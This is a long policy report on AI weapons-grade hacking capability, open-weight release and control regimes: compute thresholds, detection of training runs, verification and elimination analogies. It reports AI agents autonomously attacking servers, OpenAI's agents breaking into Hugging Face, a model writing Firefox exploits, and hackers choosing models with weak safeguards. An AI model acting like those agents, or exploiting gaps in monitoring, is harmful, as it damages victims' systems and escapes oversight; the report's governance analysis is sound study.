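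CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of these organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company gave another news outlet a much higher figure of about 140 compromised targets, including cases where it had only moderate confidence. It also quotes a CrowdStrike executive who put the pace at more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with at most 40 for a person at a keyboard.

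This was a clear advance on a campaign that came to light in August. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a lone attacker whose DeepSeek agent chose its own targets, downloaded exploits and launched attacks. All of the agent's attacks failed, but the attacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three.

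In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, researchers at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said hackers prefer DeepSeek to stronger Chinese models because it has weak safeguards and is cheap to run. They had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive. A 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone read 1.4 billion tokens. At AISI's rates, that would cost about $17 with V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude, though the group may have used another version of DeepSeek.

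None of this proves that open release made the Vapor Panda campaign possible, because iTnews does not report whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used the service DeepSeek sells on its own servers. DeepSeek could have closed the group's account if it used the service, but nobody could have stopped it from using downloaded weights. NDTV also describes hackers using ChatGPT and Claude Code, so keeping a model closed does not keep out every attacker.

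Epoch AI's own tests show more clearly what a model with published weights can do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before users receive it in an update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that one such model, GLM-5.3, had turned these fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the least cautious developer decides

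When several well-meaning developers hold a dangerous capability, each has to judge whether publishing it would do more good than harm, and their estimates will differ. If publishing would be harmful, most of them may hold back, but a single developer who is too optimistic can still publish. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one of them makes a serious mistake, even if nobody is reckless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery.

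If each of n holders has a probability p of publishing in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten holders each independently have a 10% chance of publishing in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Over five years it exceeds 99%. To keep the yearly chance below 10%, each holder's chance of publishing would have to fall to about 1%.

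The formula assumes that developers decide independently, which a shared rule can change. If all ten developers follow the same decision, and there is a 10% chance that it favours publishing, the chance of publication falls from 65% to 10%. A rule can also make each developer more cautious. Suppose it reduces the yearly chance of publishing to 1% for each developer it binds. If it binds all ten, the chance that somebody publishes is just under 10%. If one developer stays outside the rule and keeps its original 10% chance, the total is 18%, and with five outside it is 44%. If the single outsider instead has a 90% chance of publishing, the total is 91%, and the restraint of the other nine makes almost no difference.

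For most of 2026, the leading Chinese developers were outsiders of this kind. Epoch AI's table of models shows that Moonshot published weights in January and April, and Z.ai in February and April. Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot with Kimi K3 in July. A 10% yearly chance of release is far too low for companies that publish weights every few months.

They also gave outsiders little reason to trust their judgment of the risks. The research firm SemiAnalysis analyzed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found that only 3.6% came with published safety test results, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. Some companies may have run tests without publishing them. But a developer who has not measured a model's hacking ability can be very wrong about it, and the curse gets worse as such errors grow.

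### The case for publishing

Supporters of open weights dispute the assumption so far that publication would be harmful, and an industry letter of July 2026 argued that open weights help defenders. Their best example comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that month, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Cisco has published open-weight models designed to find flaws in code.

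Open weights have advantages for a defender under attack. As AISI points out, the user can run the model without sending data to its maker, and the maker cannot alter or withdraw it. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, thinks the defensive argument is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital takes longer.

Both could be right about different targets. A company with skilled security staff can put a new model to work within days, as Hugging Face did, while an organisation that takes months to install updates lets attackers use it first. The Hugging Face case also involved a model several months behind the frontier, so it is better evidence for publishing models that far behind than for publishing the newest capability immediately.

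Anthropic takes a stricter position, at least on distilled models. It argues that these models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that publishing them multiplies the danger, because the capability then spreads beyond any single government's control. It wants tighter chip controls as well as measures against distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation. That is a reason to check its claims about how much they copied, but not to dismiss its argument about release.

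### What American law can reach

American export law can restrict selling a technology more than publishing it, because the main export regulations exempt software and technology that is already public. The Commerce Department kept to that distinction when it first issued controls on model weights, in January 2025. The rule covered closed models trained with more than a set amount of compute and excluded open-weight models. The department abandoned the rule that May.

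A direct ban on publishing would also raise a First Amendment question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, although the government may still restrict it for a strong enough reason. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code, but researchers do study them and publish what they find. A narrow rule for models with a proven dangerous capability would probably be more likely to survive a court challenge than a general licensing system.

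The US government has hardly tried to stop open release so far. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not cover open ones. Even a binding American ban would not have covered most of the leading open-weight models of 2026, because their developers are Chinese.

### China's turn towards conditions

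DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all answer to the Chinese government, so one binding rule could replace their separate decisions about whether to release models openly. China's draft export ban of October 2026 therefore has more potential to limit open release than anything the US could do alone, though it is not yet binding.

In November Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. This does not necessarily show new caution, because Epoch AI's table shows that the company had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its September 2025 flagship. Meta, once the most prominent American publisher of weights, also withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026. A company can have purely commercial reasons for withholding weights, since customers who cannot download a model have to pay for access to it.

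DeepSeek's change of position is more striking. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that even the most powerful models would be open, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. On 3 December the company published a policy under which it may keep the weights of its strongest models to itself. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the three levels:

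- L1 covers models weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish their weights.
- L2 covers models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the global frontier. Before publishing, DeepSeek must analyse whether the model crosses any of its red lines, reduce the risks, test the model without safeguards and obtain explicit approval. It must also consider releasing the model in stages.
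- L3 covers models at or above the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show an adequate margin of safety and documents this internally.

DeepSeek applies the levels separately to four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that a model can trail in general rankings and still reach a high level in one area. DeepSeek decides whether to allow downloads separately from whether to offer online access, so it could sell a capability through its website while withholding the weights. Inc. Russia reports that if the company cannot show a margin of safety, it may delay the model, replace it with another version or limit particular abilities. Alibaba and Tencent had already released models with reduced hacking abilities.

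The policy addresses a real weakness in earlier practice, since anyone who downloads a model can obtain it without its safeguards. But its thresholds are relative to other developers' models. A model with a given hacking ability would be L3 if DeepSeek finished it while that ability was at the frontier, L2 six months later, when the frontier had advanced, and L1 once another developer had published something stronger. Given the lags that AISI and Epoch AI measured, DeepSeek's models would seldom reach L3. The policy can therefore delay the release of a fixed capability, but it sets no level of ability that DeepSeek would never publish.

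Relative thresholds also preserve the influence of the least cautious developer. If Z.ai publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's limit for easy release rises too. This makes some sense, because a second model of equal strength adds little to the danger of the first. However, if all developers except one adopted this policy, that one could raise the limit for all the others.

Nobody outside DeepSeek enforces the policy. The approval comes from an internal ethics committee, and the company bases its red lines mainly on expert judgment. By early December it had not withheld any model under the new rules. DeepSeek reversed its position in five months and could reverse it again if rivals gained users by publishing.

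### Recalling what is already published

Such rules apply only to future releases. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that proved able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely. The developer of ARTEX likewise withdrew the program's code in October 2026 because of misuse, but iTnews found that copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition remained in use.

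Withdrawing a published model can still make it less convenient to use. Download sites can remove the file, and hosting companies can refuse to run it. These steps may stop most individuals from using a model as large as Kimi K3, but not a state or a well-funded gang. They can't control copies of smaller models from the day the models are released.

Withholding new releases can prevent open-weight models from becoming more capable, but it cannot remove capabilities from models that are already public. If every developer stopped publishing models after GLM-5.3, anyone with a copy of that model, the necessary chips and about $1,000 could still try to turn the next Firefox fix into an exploit.

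## What can be detected, and the control regimes built on detection

To stop people from acquiring a capability, a government first has to notice that they are acquiring it. Training a model can be easier to detect than running one, because training can take a building that draws as much power as a town, while a finished model can run in an ordinary office.

### What an observer can see

A large training run is the easiest activity to spot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia data-centre chips, draw about 130 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that a site of this kind needs substations and large transmission lines, and gives off heat that satellites can measure. Aluminium smelters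 and desalination plants use similar amounts of power, so inspectors would still have to visit, but they would recognise a data centre as soon as they were inside.

A few companies' sales records also show where most AI chips went, because Nvidia designs most of the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. But the records have gaps, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

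Smaller projects are much harder to find. The next table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would need for a given amount of training, measured in arithmetic operations. The last column is their guess at how soon a determined government could register all clusters of that size on its territory.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 10^22 operations | Time to perform 10^24 operations | All such clusters registered by |
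|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Second year |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

At these speeds, a run of 10^25 operations would take 1,000 H100s about four months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. A 1,000-chip site draws only about 1.3 megawatts, while some 500 data centres around the world have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Governments have to rely mainly on sales records, inspections and informants to find small sites.

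Developers can also train one model across several sites. They usually keep the chips together because the chips have to exchange weight updates throughout the run, but newer methods need less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters, so these runs don't show that anyone can train a frontier model this way. Splitting a run across sites still makes it harder to detect, because none of the sites has to be large. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), cloud companies would struggle to recognise such a run unless they shared information with each other.

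When someone misuses a model through a company's service, the company can see the requests, the answers, the account and the payments. A government sees only what the company reports. Many companies already monitor their services for customers who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues consider it unclear how much this monitoring misses.

The release of an open-weight model is easy to detect because the developer announces it. A hosting site can then count downloads, but it can't tell what each user intends. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4chan, a language model that learned from racist hate speech. By the time it disappeared from the site, users had downloaded almost 1,500 copies. Anyone who had downloaded it could then share copies without the site's knowledge.

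Running a downloaded model privately leaves the fewest visible traces. The sixteen data-centre chips needed for Kimi K3 may appear in a seller's records, but a gaming card that runs a smaller model looks like millions of others. Outsiders can't see the requests, so an attack may be the first visible sign of misuse.

| Activity | Visible sign | Who can see it | What happens as costs fall |
|---|---|---|---|
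| Large training run | Buildings, heat, power lines, chip purchases | Foreign intelligence agencies, power companies, chip sellers | The sign remains at the frontier, but a fixed capability soon needs a smaller site |
| Small training run | Chip purchases, staff who talk | Chip sellers, domestic authorities | More capabilities come within reach of such runs |
| Distributed training run | Chip purchases, data traffic between sites | Cloud and internet companies, if they share information | Fewer or smaller sites are enough |
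| Misuse through a service | Requests, answers, accounts, payments | The company that runs the model | The sign remains, but attackers can more easily do without the service |
| Download | A file transfer | The hosting site | Files shrink, and copies spread from more places |
| Private running | Chip purchases and electricity use, if the model is large | Chip sellers, and victims after an attack | The sign disappears once the model fits on an ordinary computer |

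### Why a compute threshold expires

Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so many proposals set a compute threshold instead of restricting dangerous models directly. A training run that uses more operations than the threshold needs permission or is illegal. A developer can calculate in advance how many operations a run will use, and inspectors can check that figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

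*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. The second condition fails for any fixed capability if people keep finding cheaper ways to reproduce it. Suppose that a capability takes C operations today, that the threshold is T, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. A developer can reach the capability without crossing the threshold after

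t = ln(C/T) / ln(g) years

If the number of operations needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, in line with Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a capability that needs 10^25 operations today will pass below a limit of 10^24 after about 1.3 years and below 10^22 after about 3.9. If the number falls only threefold each year, those times rise to 2.1 and 6.3 years. If it falls 16-fold, they drop to 0.8 and 2.5 years.

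Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but they would have to find smaller and smaller projects. Sixteen H100s take two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the compute needed to reproduce a capability that requires that much today falls sixfold each year, the same chips could reproduce it in about four months a year from now, and in about three weeks the year after.

The power a project needs falls even faster, because chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. A training run that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 14 next year and 1.4 the year after, if it took the same time. A satellite analyst who could easily find the 130-megawatt site would have little chance of picking out the 1.4-megawatt one.

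Kembery calls the assumptions behind such thresholds the "Big Compute" paradigm. If capable models need enormous clusters, then few companies can build them, the size of a run gives regulators advance warning, and the hardware is physical and hard to hide. Kembery lists five developments that weaken these assumptions, under the acronym SHADOW:

- Small models reach dangerous capabilities with little compute.
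- Hidden models escape a regulator's notice because they fall below a reporting threshold, because nobody reports them properly, or because they come from another jurisdiction.
- Augmented models gain new abilities after training, through better instructions or fine-tuning.
- Decentralised processes spread training or running over many machines.
- Open-weight models spare their users the cost of training.

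The five reinforce one another. For example, open weights let people augment a model. Kembery cites work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that some improvements made after training helped as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, for less than 1% of the cost. Some of these improvements change only the instructions a model receives, so a count of training operations would not include them.

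Kembery wrote in July 2024, when decentralised training was at an early stage. One network described in the dissertation offered 85 data-centre chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Open-weight models were already competitive, and they remain a more immediate problem for a threshold than decentralised training, because they let people skip the training that the threshold regulates.

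### Superintelligence Strategy: three barriers against rogue actors

Two proposals from 2025 show how governments might build a control regime on these signs. The less restrictive one, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), aims to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It predicts that great powers will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. For everyone else, it proposes non-proliferation in three parts.

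*Compute security* means knowing where high-end chips are and keeping smugglers from moving them. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officers would visit the sites, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the declared chips were still there. Chips could also report which country they were in and stop working without regular authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

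*Information security* means protecting weights and research ideas. Companies would vet their staff, limit who can reach the weights and watch for insiders who might leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop well-resourced terrorists, but not the spies of a superpower. They believe keeping out the best state hackers could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers, many of them Chinese, that American companies depend on. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

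*AI security* covers models that people use through a company. Developers would train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and would filter both questions and answers. A virologist could get fuller access after an identity check, and the company could withdraw it after misuse. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable for serious harm.

Compute security works best against large clusters, which rogue actors are the least likely to build. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. This is probably true of a site with 10,000 chips, but doubtful for one with 1,000. They also report a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and test scores, which makes chip controls useful at the frontier but a much weaker barrier to a fixed capability.

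AI security targets misuse through companies' own services, which is the activity they can see best. It does nothing about models that people run themselves, so the strategy depends heavily on the ban on publishing weights. Other governments would learn of a violation almost immediately because the weights would be public. However, they could not recall the weights, so the ban has to deter developers from publishing or let someone test a model before its release.

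Hendrycks and colleagues call non-proliferation "not a permanent solution", and want governments to use the time it provides to protect critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Their goal is therefore delay, with local control as the means. A regime with that goal can tolerate some smuggled chips and missed clusters.

### The MIRI draft: limiting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have a much more ambitious aim. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this might take decades. Misuse is a secondary concern for them, though they expect a halt to reduce it as well. Their draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules for training:

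| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods only |
| Less than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Before a monitored run, the developer would have to submit all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

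Governments would also move every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The draft allows 120 days for the move, although its timetable for clusters close to the 16-chip threshold extends into a second year.

The ban would cover models well behind today's frontier. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low, at 10^24 operations, partly to allow for better training methods. But if those methods improved sixfold each year, in less than a year developers could match both models without exceeding the limit.

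The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that limiting research is normally a bad idea, but they see three ways continued research would defeat the agreement.

Steady progress is the most predictable case. At the 3x yearly rate they use, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks to a third of its size each year, until ordinary home computers are dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

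Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another jump of that size could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning. Researchers might also find a different way to build AI that needs far less compute.

If such restrictions cut the yearly gain from 6x to 1.5x, then by the threshold formula a capability that needs 10^25 operations today would take 17 years to fall below 10^22, instead of 3.9. The list of approved methods serves the same purpose by stopping developers from using newly discovered techniques in monitored runs.

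The restricted research includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. Such a rule has some precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it, although courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

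To enforce these limits, governments would have to watch people as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed. They estimate that tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The restrictions on research would keep the compute thresholds useful, but they are the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

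### Verification when training spreads out

Governments must be able to check that others are keeping an agreement. For military AI, Lamberth and Scharre describe doing this through intrusive inspections, limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, and restrictions on computing hardware. A model's hacking skill has no outward features, so both proposals depend on hardware and inspections. An inspection that proves compliance may also reveal military secrets, so the MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though some countries may consider this unfair.

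Distributed training threatens both proposals because they rely on tracking large groups of chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models training on clusters below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, and recommends tracking chips, examining financial records and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. *The Closing Window* suggests that memory limits might be enough. If they are not, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, which would make the system more intrusive, or ask internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for distributed runs.

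*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that distributed training will make inspections for hidden clusters less effective. Whistleblower programmes and records that follow each chip from owner to owner could still work, because neither depends on finding a large building. But the records may be incomplete for older chips that have already changed hands.

Researchers disagree about how long large training runs will stay visible. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think these runs are likely to be highly visible for now because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the assumption of centralised training "increasingly fragile" and says it could erode within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed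 computing, so controlling it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere.

Mueller's objection is strongest against a regime that tries to control every fixed capability permanently. It is weaker against monitoring the frontier, provided that leading developers still need far more chips than anyone can disperse without being detected.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a cluster still need to know what its owner is using it for. Distinguishing training from running a finished model is fairly practical, at least with the methods of 2025. Training requires much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could allow only slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. More of this monitoring might eventually be built into the chips, though Scher and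 colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

Detecting whether someone is using a finished model for harm is much harder. Inspectors would have to examine the requests and answers, which may contain trade secrets or private information, and the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem by letting people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They add that once merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures.

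The draft would still make some private use detectable. It would require any group of chips with more than 1.28 terabytes of fast memory to move to a declared, monitored facility. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so anyone who wanted to hold the whole model in fast memory would have to use chips in such a facility. Smaller models would still go undetected, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using weights that are already public. They hope only to prevent large modifications, by banning further training above 10^23 operations.

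That limit may be too high to stop some useful changes. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, 10^23 is 1% of the original compute, and the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied used less than that. Inspectors who checked only for illegal training would also miss an owner who used an unmodified model to write exploits.

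## Whether a capability can be eliminated

A control regime that overlooks a few private holders can still slow a capability's spread, but it cannot eliminate the capability. The case for thinking that governments could achieve elimination, worldwide and for good, rests on four premises:

- Inspectors can find every copy.
- They can destroy the copies they find.
- Nobody can soon remake the capability.
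- Every holder agrees to give it up, or somebody can compel them.

Governments can permanently eliminate a capability only if they find and destroy every copy and nobody can remake it. How plausible this is depends on how far the capability has already spread.

| Premise | Not yet created | Held by a few companies | In published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can find every copy | True, because there are none | Plausible, unless someone has stolen or hidden one | False in practice |
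| They can destroy what they find | True, for the same reason | True | True, one copy at a time |
| Nobody can soon remake it | True only while everyone able to build it refrains | False while rivals train similar models | False, and surviving copies make remaking unnecessary |
| Every holder agrees or can be compelled | Must cover everyone able to build it | Possible if a few governments agree | False in practice |

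Suppose the few companies with the strongest hacking models agreed to delete them. They would also have to delete backups, versions saved during training and any smaller models distilled from them, but they know where those files are. Inspectors could check the servers, though they could not rule out a hidden copy. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state can change its software as soon as inspectors leave, much faster than it could build another missile or enrichment plant.

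Rivals are a bigger problem. If the leading developers deleted the capability, others might catch up in roughly four to seven months, the lag that AISI measured for open-weight models, or somewhat later if they could no longer distil the leaders' models. To keep the capability from returning, governments would have to stop everyone else from training comparable models, as the MIRI draft proposes for superintelligence. They would also have to deny the capability to defenders, including the firms that used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own products.

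Once weights are public, the number of copies decides the matter. If inspectors have a probability q of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, the chance that none of N copies survives is

P = q^N

If each copy independently has a 99% chance of being eliminated, the chance of eliminating all of them is 95% for five copies. For 1,500 copies, about the number of GPT-4chan downloads, it is about one in 3.5 million. Even if the chance for each copy were 99.9%, the chance of eliminating all 1,500 would be only 22%. The real odds would be worse, because the people most determined to keep a copy will hide it best, and one surviving copy can quickly become thousands.

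### Smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. Most infected people developed a distinctive rash, so health workers could look for cases by showing villagers a picture of it. The virus had no animal host from which it could return. The vaccine worked well, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War.

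Health workers also did not need to find every trace of the virus. In nature it survives only by passing from one person to another, so once they had vaccinated the people around each case, the remaining chains of infection died out. A model's weights don't have to keep spreading to survive. A copy left on a drive in a cupboard will still work in ten years if the drive does and someone has a computer to run it.

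The smallpox eradication campaign ended infections, but the virus still exists. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold official stocks. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health. Scientists have also published the virus's genetic sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team described building horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000 using DNA ordered from a company.

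All four premises roughly held for smallpox infections. But governments missed some copies of the virus itself, two holders have kept theirs, and remaking the virus has become easier since 1980. An AI capability is more like the virus than the infections, because anyone with a stored copy can start using it again at any time.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Nearly every state has joined. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them under international inspection. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed by all members to more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

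Destroying chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention was slow but it worked. The United States finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Inspectors were less certain to find all the weapons, because they started from what each state chose to declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but in 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its declared stocks. Less than six months later, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

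An outsider often can't tell whether a chemical agent came from a hidden stock or from new production. Either would mean that somebody still had the capability, so it had not been eliminated. The chemistry is in the scientific literature, and civilian industry uses many of the same ingredients. Even a religious sect, Aum Shinrikyo, made sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Destroying the stocks was still worthwhile, because an army that has destroyed thousands of tonnes of nerve agent needs factories, ingredients and time to replace them, and inspectors may notice. Deleting an AI model offers much less protection. A developer that deletes its only copy has to train a new model, but training one with the same capability gets cheaper every year. If the developer keeps even one hidden copy, it has lost nothing, because it can duplicate the file as often as it likes.

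Chemical weapons were also easier to give up than many other weapons. Lamberth and Scharre compare them with nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but which the nuclear powers have refused to abandon. They attribute the difference to military value and conclude that arms control succeeds most often when a weapon isn't especially useful. They also find that states have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances.

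Both findings count against eliminating AI hacking skills. Intelligence agencies would value a model that finds unknown flaws, and so would the companies that must fix them. A government that wanted to let defenders use such a model would have to write exceptions into its ban, and it would then no longer be trying to eliminate the capability.

### AI tools that make sexual abuse imagery

Political agreement should be much easier to reach on AI tools that make child sexual abuse imagery, or sexual images of real people without their consent. Hardly anyone defends them in public. But they depend on the ability to make realistic pictures, which film-makers and advertisers also use, and many image generators can run on a home computer. The tools are hard to eliminate despite strong political will, because the files are already in circulation. People still share copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5,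 for example, although its distributors withdrew it.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, adds two prohibitions to the AI Act that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), a company may not market a system intended to produce either kind of material. It also may not market a system that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification.

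The safeguards might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Euronews (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and national authorities can remove unsafe products from the EU market.

The law does not try to eliminate the underlying capability. Under its preamble, developers may continue to build systems that can generate and alter images. When users get round a safeguard, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, which allows some flexibility for open releases. A company that runs its model on a website can block a newly discovered workaround for everyone, while a developer that has published the weights can only offer a new version, which users may not adopt.

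The prohibitions also cover "deployers" who use a system to make child sexual abuse material, even if the system itself is lawful. But the AI Act generally doesn't count people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes as deployers, so criminal law has to deal with them. EU negotiators have agreed on a directive that would help. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse*, the directive criminalises designing or adapting AI systems to produce this material, as well as distributing such systems.

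Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also covers possession. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes programs, services and information in electronic form, so model weights adapted for the purpose would count. A person has a defence if they received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. A general image model probably falls outside the offence until someone adapts it, because the Act covers only things made or adapted for this purpose.

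The same Act deals with "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes a separate offence that covers making and adapting them. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but in late July the official text still listed the offence concerning child abuse image-generators as not in force.

### What the figures show, and what a ban can do

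The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, says it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and just over 4,500 for 2025.

These counts cover only still images, and 2025 may be a low base. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total for images and videos together at 8,029, up 14% on the year before. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) counts 3,440 videos in 2025, a rise of 26,362%, which implies that analysts found about 13 in 2024. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Even so,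 if the pace of early 2026 continued, the year's total for still images would be well above the 2024 level.

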